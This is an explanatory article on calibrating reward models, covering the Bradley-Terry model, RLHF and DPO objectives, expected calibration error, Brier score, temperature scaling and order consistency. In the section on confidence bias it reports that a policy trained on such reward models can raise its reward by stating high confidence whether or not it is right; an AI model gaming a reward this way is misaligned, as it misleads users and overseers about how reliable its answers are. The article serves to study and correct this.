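# Calibration of reward models and how it differs from pairwise preference accuracy

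## Reward models and the Bradley-Terry model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that maps a prompt and a response to one number, the reward score, used as a measure of how good the response is. Developers fit the model to human judgements, most often choices between two responses to the same prompt, and then use its scores in place of further human judgements. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025), a benchmark for reward models, lists their main uses: training language models by reinforcement learning, filtering training data, and picking the best of several candidate responses to a user's request.

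Researchers usually judge a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Calibration is how closely the probabilities implied by the scores match how often people choose each response. The Bradley-Terry model is the usual formula for converting scores into these probabilities.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) report in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that their early labelers struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and that in synthetic tests a model learned almost as much from comparisons as from numbers. So the standard pipeline starts by asking people to compare responses rather than grade them.

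In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model on human preferences between summaries. They began with a language model that had already learned to summarise Reddit posts from human-written examples. They sampled pairs of summaries from this model and other sources and paid labelers to pick the better one in each pair, eventually collecting 64,832 comparisons. To build the reward model, they took a copy of the summarising model, added a layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to give the higher number to the summary the labeler had picked. They then used a reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to adjust the original summariser so that its summaries got high scores from the reward model.

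Researchers call the language model in this last step a policy, a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. The reference policy is the same model before reward training. In a test on summaries, labelers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained this way to the human-written summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only from examples.

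Labelers sometimes disagree, and so do researchers. In the same project, two researchers picked the same summary in about 73% of comparisons. For one post, by a woman anxious about shopping for a wedding dress, four labelers chose a slightly inaccurate summary and three chose an accurate one that missed the point. Because people disagree, it makes sense to describe preferences with a probability. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines the preference probability as the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers one response to the other. The seven votes on the wedding-dress summaries give an estimate of 4/7, or 57%, for the inaccurate one.

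### The formula

Write $r(x, A)$ for the score of response A to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model is the assumption that

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

where $A \succ B$ means that the annotator prefers A to B, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, or sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. As the gap grows in A's favour the probability climbs towards 100%, quickly at first and then ever more slowly.

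Solving the formula for the difference gives its most useful reading:

$$r(x,A) - r(x,B) = \log \frac{P(A \succ B \mid x)}{1 - P(A \succ B \mid x)}$$

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the preference, which is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). If 60% of annotators prefer A, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the reward difference is ln 1.5, or 0.405. If 90% prefer A, the odds are 9 and the difference is 2.197. The rewards for the wedding-dress summaries, where the vote was four to three, would differ by about 0.29.

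One justification for using the logistic function rather than another S-shaped curve goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) describes it along with about twenty others. Good's argument assumes that odds multiply along a chain, so if people favour A over B at odds of 1.5, and B over C at odds of 9, they favour A over C at odds of 13.5, which is a probability of 93%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Good showed that the log-odds for any pair must then be the difference between two numbers, one for each item, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Annotators' preferences may not satisfy the assumption that odds multiply.

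### Where the model came from

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 as a way to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, and it is named after them. In its older form, each item has a positive strength, and the probability that one item beats another is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The scores in the formula above are the logarithms of these strengths. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927, which uses the normal distribution's curve instead of the logistic one. Hamilton and colleagues note that in practice the two models usually fit data about equally well.

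Chess still uses a version of the Bradley-Terry model. The Elo rating is a Bradley-Terry score rescaled so that a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. A gap of about 70 points corresponds to a 60% chance of winning, and a gap of about 382 points to a 90% chance.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought the Bradley-Terry model to deep reinforcement learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), where they explained it by comparison with Elo ratings. They worked with Atari games and simulated robots, not language models. People watched two clips, each a second or two long, and said which showed the better behaviour. A clip's score was the sum of the predicted rewards over its frames. The paper also assumes a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes at a constant rate even when the choice is easy. Under that assumption, no preference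 probability can exceed 95%, and a score difference of 2.197 corresponds to a preference probability of 86% instead of 90%. Later work on language models mostly dropped this adjustment.

Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to a pretrained language model, GPT-2. Their labelers picked the best of four texts, so the probability of choosing a text was the exponential of that text's score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. With two options, this reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula. The summarisation work followed in 2020. In 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* used a reward model to train the InstructGPT models to follow general instructions.

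### The training loss

Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the observed choices become as probable as possible. For a dataset of prompts $x$, each with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

with the average running over all labelled pairs. For each pair the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the labeler made. It is near zero for a choice that the model gave a high probability, and it grows without limit for a choice that the model held to be nearly impossible.

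When 60 of 100 annotators choose response A over response B, the average loss is 0.693 if both responses have the same score. It falls to 0.673 if A's score is 0.405 higher, but rises to 0.984 if A's score is 2.197 higher, because each of the 40 choices of B then adds a loss of 2.303. If d is A's score minus B's, the slope of the average loss with respect to d is $\sigma(d) - 0.6$, so the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of choosing A equals the observed share.

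If all 100 annotators chose A, a larger reward gap always lowers the loss a little further, so no finite gap minimizes it. Hamilton and colleagues give the general condition for finite scores, which is that however the items are split into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other at least once. Language-model data seldom come close to meeting this condition for a single prompt. Ziegler and colleagues, for instance, sent only 5% of their queries to five different labelers. A pair with a single label looks unanimous, so a reward model can learn a 60% preference only by pooling labels from many similar pairs through shared parameters. Ziegler and colleagues also trained their reward model for only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting the labels.

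### What comparisons fix and what they leave free

The formula and the loss use only the differences between scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss, and the added constant can differ between prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such a prompt-dependent shift. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi et al., 2026) points out that equivalent reward functions cannot be told apart with any number of comparisons. A score of zero therefore has no meaning of its own, and comparisons alone cannot show whether both responses to a prompt are good or both are bad.

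Developers pick a zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0, and the InstructGPT team did the same with the demonstrations its labelers had written. The summarisation paper loosely describes the score of one summary as the log-odds that it is the better one. After the shift, this can be read roughly as the log-odds that it is better than a human-written summary that scores 0.

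Multiplication is another matter, since it changes the differences.

| Difference in score | Odds | Preference probability | After adding 5 to both scores | After doubling both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.405 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 60% | 69% |
| 2.197 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 90% | 99% |

Doubling every score squares the predicted odds. Halving every score takes their square root, which turns a 90% prediction into 75% and a 60% prediction into 55%. Multiplying the scores by any positive number other than 1 keeps the responses in the same order but changes every prediction except 50%. Because the loss depends on the predictions, comparisons determine the scale of the scores, given the logistic function and enough data in which people disagree.

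A developer can still discard this scale after training by normalising the scores. Ziegler and colleagues normalised theirs to mean 0 and variance 1 to keep the scale consistent whenever they retrained the reward model, and Christiano and colleagues likewise gave their rewards a constant standard deviation. Shifting the mean doesn't affect the predicted probabilities, but dividing by the standard deviation changes them, so a difference of 0.405 no longer corresponds to 60% unless the standard deviation was already 1.

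### Two ways to use the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N. The reference policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one is the output. This requires no further training, but it uses a lot of computation because every answer requires N samples. Stiennon and colleagues, who went as far as N = 2048, call the method inefficient.

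The alternative is to train the policy itself, as in the last step of the summarisation work. Raising the average score without restraint would lead the policy to strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. For a given prompt the objective is to choose the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

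The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of the response's new probability divided by its old one. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The weight β sets the price of moving away. (Some authors, Halpern and colleagues among them, write 1/β where this formula has β, so that a large β means a light penalty.)

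Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and to keep its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments with story continuations, the labelers judged only style, so the penalty was also meant to keep the text coherent and on topic.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

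The formula multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by the exponential of the response's score divided by β, then divides by the total, $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities again sum to 1. This shifts probability from responses with low scores to responses with high scores. A response that has zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, whatever its score.

Suppose the reference policy writes response A with probability 1% and response B with probability 4%, and A scores 2.197 higher. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of A against B by 9, so A goes from a quarter as likely as B to more than twice as likely. With β = 2, the factor is only 3, and B remains more likely. Each prompt's arbitrary constant also cancels here, because adding 5 to every score multiplies every term by the same factor, which dividing by $Z(x)$ removes. Rafailov and colleagues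 state in a lemma that equivalent reward functions lead to the same optimal policy.

Computing $Z(x)$ directly is infeasible for a language model because it is a sum over every possible response. PPO approaches the solution iteratively and may stop short of it. In a test with a known reward function, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best score attainable at each distance from the reference policy. Their trained policies scored clearly below it after two million sampled texts, though longer training closed most of the gap. Best-of-N also effectively moves the policy. Its divergence from the reference policy is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 0.6 for N = 4 and 6.6 for N = 2048. When Stiennon and colleagues compared the two methods at equal average score, labelers found the summaries about equally good, but PPO had moved farther from the reference policy.

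Rafailov and colleagues found a way around both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Solving the equation above for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The resulting loss contains only the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy assign to the responses, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises it directly on the comparisons. A policy trained this way defines an implicit reward model, in which a response's reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy.

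## What calibration is, and why pairwise accuracy does not measure it

Pairwise accuracy depends only on which of two responses gets the higher score, whereas calibration also depends on how much higher that score is, because the Bradley-Terry model turns the difference into a probability. A change to the scores can therefore make a reward model poorly calibrated without affecting its accuracy.

### Pairwise accuracy

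Suppose a test set holds n labelled pairs, and in pair i the annotator chose response $y_{w,i}$ over response $y_{l,i}$. Pairwise accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,r(x_i,y_{w,i}) > r(x_i,y_{l,i})\,\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and as 0 if it does not. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for testing reward models that also estimate their own uncertainty, calls this quantity the win rate and treats a tie as an error.

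Pairwise accuracy counts a prediction as correct when the reward model scores the annotator's choice above the other response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this happens exactly when the predicted probability of that choice is above 50%, so a prediction of 51% counts the same as one of 99.9%. Accuracy also stays the same under any change to the scores that keeps their order.

### Preference calibration

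Write $\hat p$ for the model's predicted probability that an annotator prefers A to B. The model has preference calibration if

$$P(A \succ B \mid \hat p = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Among the pairs for which a calibrated reward model predicts a 70% chance that annotators prefer the first response, they prefer it 70% of the time. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used the same condition for image and text classifiers, where 80 of every 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) extends the idea to rankings of several responses.

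Few pairs in a test set get the same prediction, so researchers sort the predictions into bins, such as ten intervals of width 0.1. A reliability diagram plots how often annotators preferred the first response in each bin against the predicted probability. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. An overconfident reward model produces a flatter line. For example, annotators might prefer the first response in 75% of the pairs with a prediction near 90%, and in 25% of those with a prediction near 10%.

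The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between prediction and frequency:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{freq}(B_m) - \text{pred}(B_m)\,\big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin m, $\text{pred}(B_m)$ is their average, and $\text{freq}(B_m)$ is the share of those pairs in which the annotator preferred the first response. Zero is the best value. Guo and colleagues also describe a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, for uses where the worst case matters more than the average.

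### Absolute calibration

Absolute calibration concerns single responses. Let $q(x,y)$ be a model's predicted probability that response y is good by some standard, such as factual correctness. The model has absolute calibration if

$$P(y \text{ is good} \mid q(x,y) = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

A Bradley-Terry reward model does not supply such a probability, because its scores have no fixed zero point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a developer who wants to block unsafe answers below some confidence level therefore needs a further calibration layer to convert scores into probabilities. Even that layer may work poorly if its only input is the score, since the zero point can differ from prompt to prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, recommends judging reward models by held-out accuracy, calibration and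 downstream behaviour, and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility.

Absolute calibration does not guarantee preference calibration either. Suppose response A is correct with probability 0.9 and response B, independently, with probability 0.6. An annotator who prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one, and otherwise flips a coin, will choose A 65% of the time. Using the log-odds of 0.9 and 0.6 as Bradley-Terry scores would give a prediction of 86%.

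### Three models with the same accuracy

Imagine a test set in which annotators prefer response A 60% of the time in half the pairs and 90% of the time in the other half. The set has enough labels for the observed frequencies to match these probabilities.

Model 1 predicts 0.6 for the first half of the pairs and 0.9 for the second, so its score differences are 0.405 and 2.197. Model 2 has the same scores multiplied by five, so its differences are 2.027 and 10.986, which give predictions of 0.884 and 0.99998. Model 3 has a difference of 1.099 for every pair and always predicts 0.75. A fourth model gives all responses the same score and always predicts 0.5.

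| Model | Predictions for A | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 and 0.9 | 75% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.165 |
| Model 2 | 0.884 and 0.99998 | 75% | 0.19 | 1.02 | 0.210 |
| Model 3 | 0.75 | 75% | 0 | 0.56 | 0.188 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% if a coin breaks ties | 0 | 0.69 | 0.250 |

The first three models all give A the higher score, so each is right in 60% of the first half and 90% of the second, or 75% overall. Model 2's predictions are too high by 0.284 in the first half and by 0.1 in the second. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, 0.19.

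Model 3 has an ECE of 0 because annotators prefer A in 75% of the pairs for which it predicts 0.75. However, it does not distinguish close pairs from easy ones, and neither its accuracy nor its ECE shows this. Model 4 is also calibrated, since it predicts 0.5 and the first response wins half the time when every pair appears in both orders, but it is useless because it never favors either response. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) makes the general point that a trivial predictor can reach zero ECE by always predicting the average of the labels.

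So neither accuracy nor ECE determines the other. Models 1 and 2 have the same accuracy but different ECE, and the fourth model has the same ECE as Model 1 but a different accuracy.

In real networks, too, higher accuracy can come with worse calibration. Guo and colleagues compared a small image classifier of an older design with a 110-layer network. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older one's confidence and accuracy roughly matched. They also followed a deep network through training. During one stretch, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities on the test data got worse. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by raising its confidence. Training a reward model on pairs with a single label creates a similar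 pressure toward higher confidence.

Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 30% of their reward models' training pairs. Across four datasets and four language models, the resulting reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. They kept most of it because flipping 30% of the labels moves preference probabilities closer to 50% without changing which response is preferred. A probability of p becomes 0.3 + 0.4p, so 90% becomes 66% and 60% becomes 54%.

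Calibration even improved for models trained on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs. Their ECE on RewardBench (the predecessor of RewardBench 2) fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped. The original model was probably overconfident on the benchmark, and the false labels happened to reduce that overconfidence by shrinking its score differences. Since flipping labels can lower ECE without making the training data better, a low ECE on its own is weak evidence of a good reward model.

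### Log loss and the Brier score

A proper scoring rule is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true probability. One example is log loss, which is the reward model's training loss applied to held-out pairs.

The Brier score, which the meteorological researcher Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is another. It is the average squared difference between the prediction and the label:

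$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat p_i - z_i)^2$$

with $z_i = 1$ if the annotator preferred the first response in pair i and 0 otherwise.

Model 1 does best on both rules because it states the true probability for every pair. Model 3 does worse, although its ECE is also 0. The Brier score separates the two ingredients neatly. Let f be the observed frequency among the pairs that share a prediction $\hat p$. With each pair counted in both orders, the score equals

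$$\text{Brier} = \tfrac{1}{4} \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big(f - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}\big(\hat p - f\big)^2$$

The last term measures miscalibration. The middle term measures discrimination, or how well the predictions separate pairs on which annotators mostly agree from pairs on which they are almost evenly split. Discrimination is 0.085 for Models 1 and 2, which separate the two kinds of pair, and 0.0625 for Model 3, which groups them together. Miscalibration worsens Model 2's score by 0.045. The fourth model has no discrimination, so its score stays at 0.25.

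Proper scoring rules all rank a perfect forecast first, but they can rank imperfect ones differently. Overconfident Model 2 beats the model that always predicts 0.5 on the Brier score but does much worse on log loss. When an annotator makes a choice to which Model 2 gave a probability of 0.00002, the log loss for that pair is about 11, while the squared difference used in the Brier score can never exceed 1. If a reward model's large score gaps are sometimes badly wrong, how it ranks against other models can therefore depend on which rule is used.

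*Diverging Preferences* (2024) tests how well a small gap between two scores identifies pairs that annotators disagree about, which is closer to pure discrimination. The result depends only on how the gaps rank by size, so Models 1 and 2 would perform the same. Model 3 would do no better than chance.

### Temperature scaling

Model 2's fault is easy to repair by dividing its scores by five. Temperature scaling is the general form of this repair. As *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes it, the developer divides a trained network's output by a positive constant T, the temperature, and tunes T after training. For a reward model, the corrected prediction is

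$$\hat p_T = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,A) - r(x,B)}{T}\right)$$

A developer would pick the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled pairs kept out of training. A value above 1 pulls every prediction towards 50%. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) calls temperature scaling arguably the most common calibration method, and notes that the best T for deep classifiers is usually above 1 because these classifiers tend to be overconfident.

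Temperature scaling is a special case of Platt scaling, which replaces a raw output z with $\sigma(az+b)$ and fits both a and b. For preference data, b must be zero, because swapping the two responses flips the sign of the score difference and must change the prediction from p to 1 − p. More flexible methods, such as isotonic regression, fit an arbitrary increasing step function to the predictions. But if the correction is nonlinear in the log-odds, the corrected log-odds for A against B and B against C no longer add up to those for A against C, so no single set of Bradley-Terry scores can produce them. Temperature scaling preserves these sums because it multiplies all score differences by the same constant.

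Temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged because dividing by T keeps the order of the scores. It can't help Model 3, since no value of T will turn a single prediction of 0.75 into separate predictions of 0.6 and 0.9. It also assumes that later pairs resemble the ones used to choose T. Guo and colleagues state this assumption for all the calibration methods they compare, and it may well fail when a reward model scores the output of a changing policy.

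### The ceiling on accuracy

No model can beat 75% accuracy in the example above. If annotators prefer A with probability p, a model that always chooses the response most annotators prefer is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. The average of this probability over all pairs is the highest accuracy any model can expect against individual labels.

In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) describe two pairs of summaries, one that split annotators 11 to 11 and one on which they agreed unanimously. On the evenly split pair, every model will match a randomly chosen annotator half the time, but a well-calibrated model can still do better than a badly calibrated one by predicting about 50%.

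Researchers often report how frequently two annotators agree, which narrows the range of possible accuracy ceilings but does not determine the exact ceiling. Shen and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 73% for general instructions. If annotators were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly divided on the other 54%, the ceiling would also be 73%. If all pairs were equally contested, about 84% of annotators would prefer the same response in each pair, and the ceiling would be about 84%. Any other mixture gives a ceiling between these values. An accuracy of 75% could therefore be impossible to reach or about nine points below the ceiling, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs.

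*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated graphic designs, estimates the ceiling on accuracy from five raters per pair. On average, a rater agreed with the panel's majority 74.1% of the time. The paper treats any model accuracy above 78% as a probable sign that test data leaked into training or that the labels were misaligned. A model that predicts majority votes can legitimately exceed 74.1%, because it may predict the majority better than a typical rater does.

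Five raters are also too few for a reliable estimate. Each rater's vote counts toward the majority, so five people tossing coins would agree with the majority 69% of the time, even though the best possible accuracy in predicting a coin toss is 50%. The same paper recommends reporting accuracy separately for pairs with different levels of rater agreement, to make it easier to see whether a model's errors fall on contested pairs or clear ones.

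### When every label is 1

Preference datasets usually store the chosen response first and the rejected one second. Accuracy is easy to compute from such records, but ECE is meaningless if computed naively from them.

Suppose we take 100 pairs from the example, 50 of each kind, with one label each. In the 60% pairs, annotators choose A 30 times and B 20 times. If the dataset always puts the chosen response first, Model 1's prediction for the first response is 0.6 in 30 records and 0.4 in 20. In the 90% pairs, it is 0.9 in 45 records and 0.1 in 5. The label "first response preferred" is 1 in all 100 records, so the observed frequency is 100% in every bin. Model 1 therefore has an ECE of 0.33 despite being perfectly calibrated, higher than the 0.26 of Model 2, which is badly overconfident.

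When every label is 1, the naive ECE is one minus the average probability the model assigns to the annotators' choices. A developer could lower Model 1's naive ECE toward 0.25, its error rate, just by multiplying its scores by larger and larger numbers.

Shen and colleagues identified this problem and proposed including each pair twice, once with the chosen response first and label 1, and once in reverse order with label 0. Model 1 then has 50 predictions of 0.6, of which 30 have label 1 and 20, from reversed records, have label 0. The frequency is 60%, which matches the prediction, and the ECE returns to 0. An earlier method uses the larger of the two probabilities in each pair and checks how often the annotator chose the higher-scoring response. Shen and colleagues note that the overall ECE is equivalent, but the reliability diagram covers only the range from 0.5 to 1.

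*RewardUQ* likewise computes ECE on pairs in both orders, which makes its reliability diagrams symmetrical about the centre. An overconfident model's line therefore lies above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. Log loss and the Brier score don't depend on the order of a pair, because reversing it changes both the prediction and the label and leaves the loss unchanged.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) still uses the one-sided format. Its reward models for simulated robots were trained on pairs in which the second item was always the preferred one. Every label is therefore 1, and the reliability diagrams show only half of the probability range. Of the five methods compared, the one with the lowest ECE had the second-lowest Brier score. An ECE computed directly from such labels would be unreliable, so the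 Brier score is safer for ranking the methods.

Even careful measurements are hard to compare across papers. Shen and colleagues found an ECE of 0.183 for a model trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench. *RewardUQ* used the same training set and benchmark with newer language models and mostly got values below 0.1. But it first screened training settings, favoring those with an ECE of at most 0.05 on validation data, so its models were chosen partly for their calibration. Its smaller models also made many predictions near 50%, which can have a low ECE even when they carry little information about what people prefer.

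### What bins can hide

ECE depends on the bins as well as on the model. Suppose a model predicts 0.62 for pairs where the true probability is 0.5, and 0.68 for an equal number of pairs where it is 0.8. Both predictions are off by 0.12. If both groups fall in the same bin, the average prediction and the average frequency are both 0.65, so the errors cancel and the ECE is 0.

Narrower bins would expose the error but contain fewer labels, so chance alone would create gaps between predicted and observed frequencies. With only 10 independent labels in a bin, the observed frequency of a 60% preference differs from 60% by 12 percentage points on average, so a perfectly calibrated model would appear to have an ECE of about 0.12. With 1,000 labels, the average difference is a little over one point.

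ECE can also jump when the scores barely change. If a model ranks 75% of pairs correctly but its score differences are all 0.0001 in size, its predicted probabilities all fall just above or just below 0.5. With a bin boundary at 0.5, the observed frequencies are 75% above it and 25% below it, so the ECE is about 0.25. Changing all the differences to exactly zero reduces the ECE to 0, while the log loss stays at 0.693 to three decimal places.

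For reasons like these, researchers often report a second measure. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), for example, repeats its analysis of image classifiers with log loss and the Brier score to check that its findings do not depend on ECE. Guo and colleagues point out that reliability diagrams do not show how many predictions fall into each bin. Readers therefore cannot tell from the diagram whether a large error in one bin affects thousands of pairs or only a handful.

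### Other meanings of "calibrated reward"

Some researchers use the word "calibration" for removing a known bias from the scores. If a reward model favours long responses regardless of their quality, for instance, a developer can estimate how much the score rises with length alone and subtract that amount. The correction can reverse the order of two responses, which temperature scaling never does, and it may raise accuracy. It need not make the predicted probabilities match preference frequencies. (In work on policy optimisation, a "calibrated" reward can also mean a response's quantile among the reference policy's responses.)

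Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, use "calibration" to mean correcting a bias towards confident wording. They took responses from RewardBench and added a line stating a confidence from 0 to 10. One widely used reward model gave a higher score to the high-confidence version of an otherwise identical response in 2,884 of 2,973 cases for good responses and 2,598 of 2,972 cases for rejected ones. A policy trained on such scores can raise its reward by stating high confidence, whether or not it is right.

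Two corrections were tried, both within PPO training. The first, PPO-M, further trains the reward model to score a chosen response higher when it is paired with high stated confidence, and a rejected response higher when it is paired with low stated confidence. Accuracy on RewardBench stayed roughly the same, at 82% compared with 83% before the correction. For rejected responses, the corrected model scored the low-confidence version higher in 62% of cases, up from 6%.

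The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during training. It removes the confidence statement, scores the bare response, and compares that score $\hat r$ with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores. With the stated confidence s rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the policy receives

$$\hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

A response that scores 1 above the average gains another 1 if the policy states full confidence and loses 1 if it states zero confidence. The adjustments reverse for a response that scores 1 below the average.

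Leng and colleagues tested the trained policies on several sets of questions, including GSM8K, a collection of school-level math problems. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B when it reasoned step by step before answering. The ECE here compares the policy's stated confidence with how often its answers were correct, so it measures the calibration of the language model, not the reward model.

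| Training method | ECE of stated confidence | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.2566 | 73.92% |
| PPO with some prompts asking for confidence | 0.2553 | 74.30% |
| PPO-M | 0.1909 | 77.03% |
| PPO-C | 0.1546 | 76.35% |

The paper's headline improvements for PPO-M, 6.44 points of ECE and 2.73 points of accuracy, are relative to the version of PPO that included prompts asking for confidence. Relative to ordinary PPO, they are slightly larger, at 6.57 and 3.11 points. When the model had to answer without reasoning first, accuracy was only about 11% under ordinary PPO and 12% under PPO-M, and ECE remained above 0.8 for both.

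The stated confidence also remained a poor guide to which answers were right. Leng and colleagues measured this with the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. In the step-by-step test, the area rose only from 0.52 under ordinary PPO to 0.55 under PPO-M and 0.56 under PPO-C. Most of the fall in ECE therefore seems to come from lower confidence overall and more correct answers, with little improvement in how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

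## The view that only the order of the scores matters

The case for ignoring calibration starts with best-of-N. This method keeps the highest-scoring of N responses to one prompt, so a change that preserves their order cannot affect the output. If g is a strictly increasing function, then

$$\arg\max_i\, g\big(r(x,y_i)\big) = \arg\max_i\, r(x,y_i)$$

The function can even differ from prompt to prompt. If three responses had scores of 1, 2 and 300 instead of 0.2, 1.1 and 3.0, best-of-N would still select the third. Model 2 from the previous section, whose scores are five times Model 1's, is overconfident, but best-of-N always selects the same response with either model because calibration doesn't affect the selection once the order is fixed.

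### Order consistency

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, extend this argument to reward modelling in general. They point out that people use neural classifiers for their accuracy even though the classifiers are often overconfident. In their view a reward model likewise has to rank outputs reliably, and need not predict preference probabilities well. They ask only that the learned reward $\hat r$ put any two prompt-response pairs in the same order as the true reward r:

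$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1) - \hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\,\big(r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0$$

The product is positive when the learned and true reward differences have the same sign. If this holds for every pair of responses, the learned reward is a strictly increasing function of the true one, $\hat r = h(r)$, and the same response maximizes both. This condition is stricter than best-of-N requires, because it also covers pairs of responses to different prompts, which best-of-N never compares.

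Nobody observes the true reward, so a developer can't check the condition directly. Sun and colleagues therefore define order consistency as the probability that the model's ordering agrees with the annotator's label, which amounts to pairwise accuracy. They assume that annotators label a tied pair at random and are more likely to label a pair correctly when the gap in true reward is larger. Accuracy is then a sensible target even with noisy labels, because annotators are right more than half the time on every pair with a real gap, so a model agrees with them most often when it puts every pair in the true order.

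Sun and colleagues also prove a bound for models that fall short of this ideal, but it needs very clean labels. If the model agrees with a share 1 − δε of the labels, it orders at least a share 1 − 4ε − δ − κ of pairs correctly, where κ is the share of pairs on which annotators fall below a required accuracy, which is about 97% when ε = 0.05. The bound can exceed 50% only if the model matches more than 98% of the labels. Two researchers on the summarisation project agreed on about 73% of comparisons, so the bound guarantees nothing useful for labels like theirs.

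### A classifier instead of Bradley-Terry

If only the order matters, developers don't have to use the Bradley-Terry loss. Sun and colleagues propose splitting each labelled pair into two examples, with the preferred response labelled 1 and the rejected one 0. Developers can then train any standard binary classifier to predict the label from the prompt and a single response, and use the log-odds of its prediction as the reward score. The classifier estimates a response's chance of winning averaged over its possible opponents, rather than against a particular opponent as a Bradley-Terry model does.

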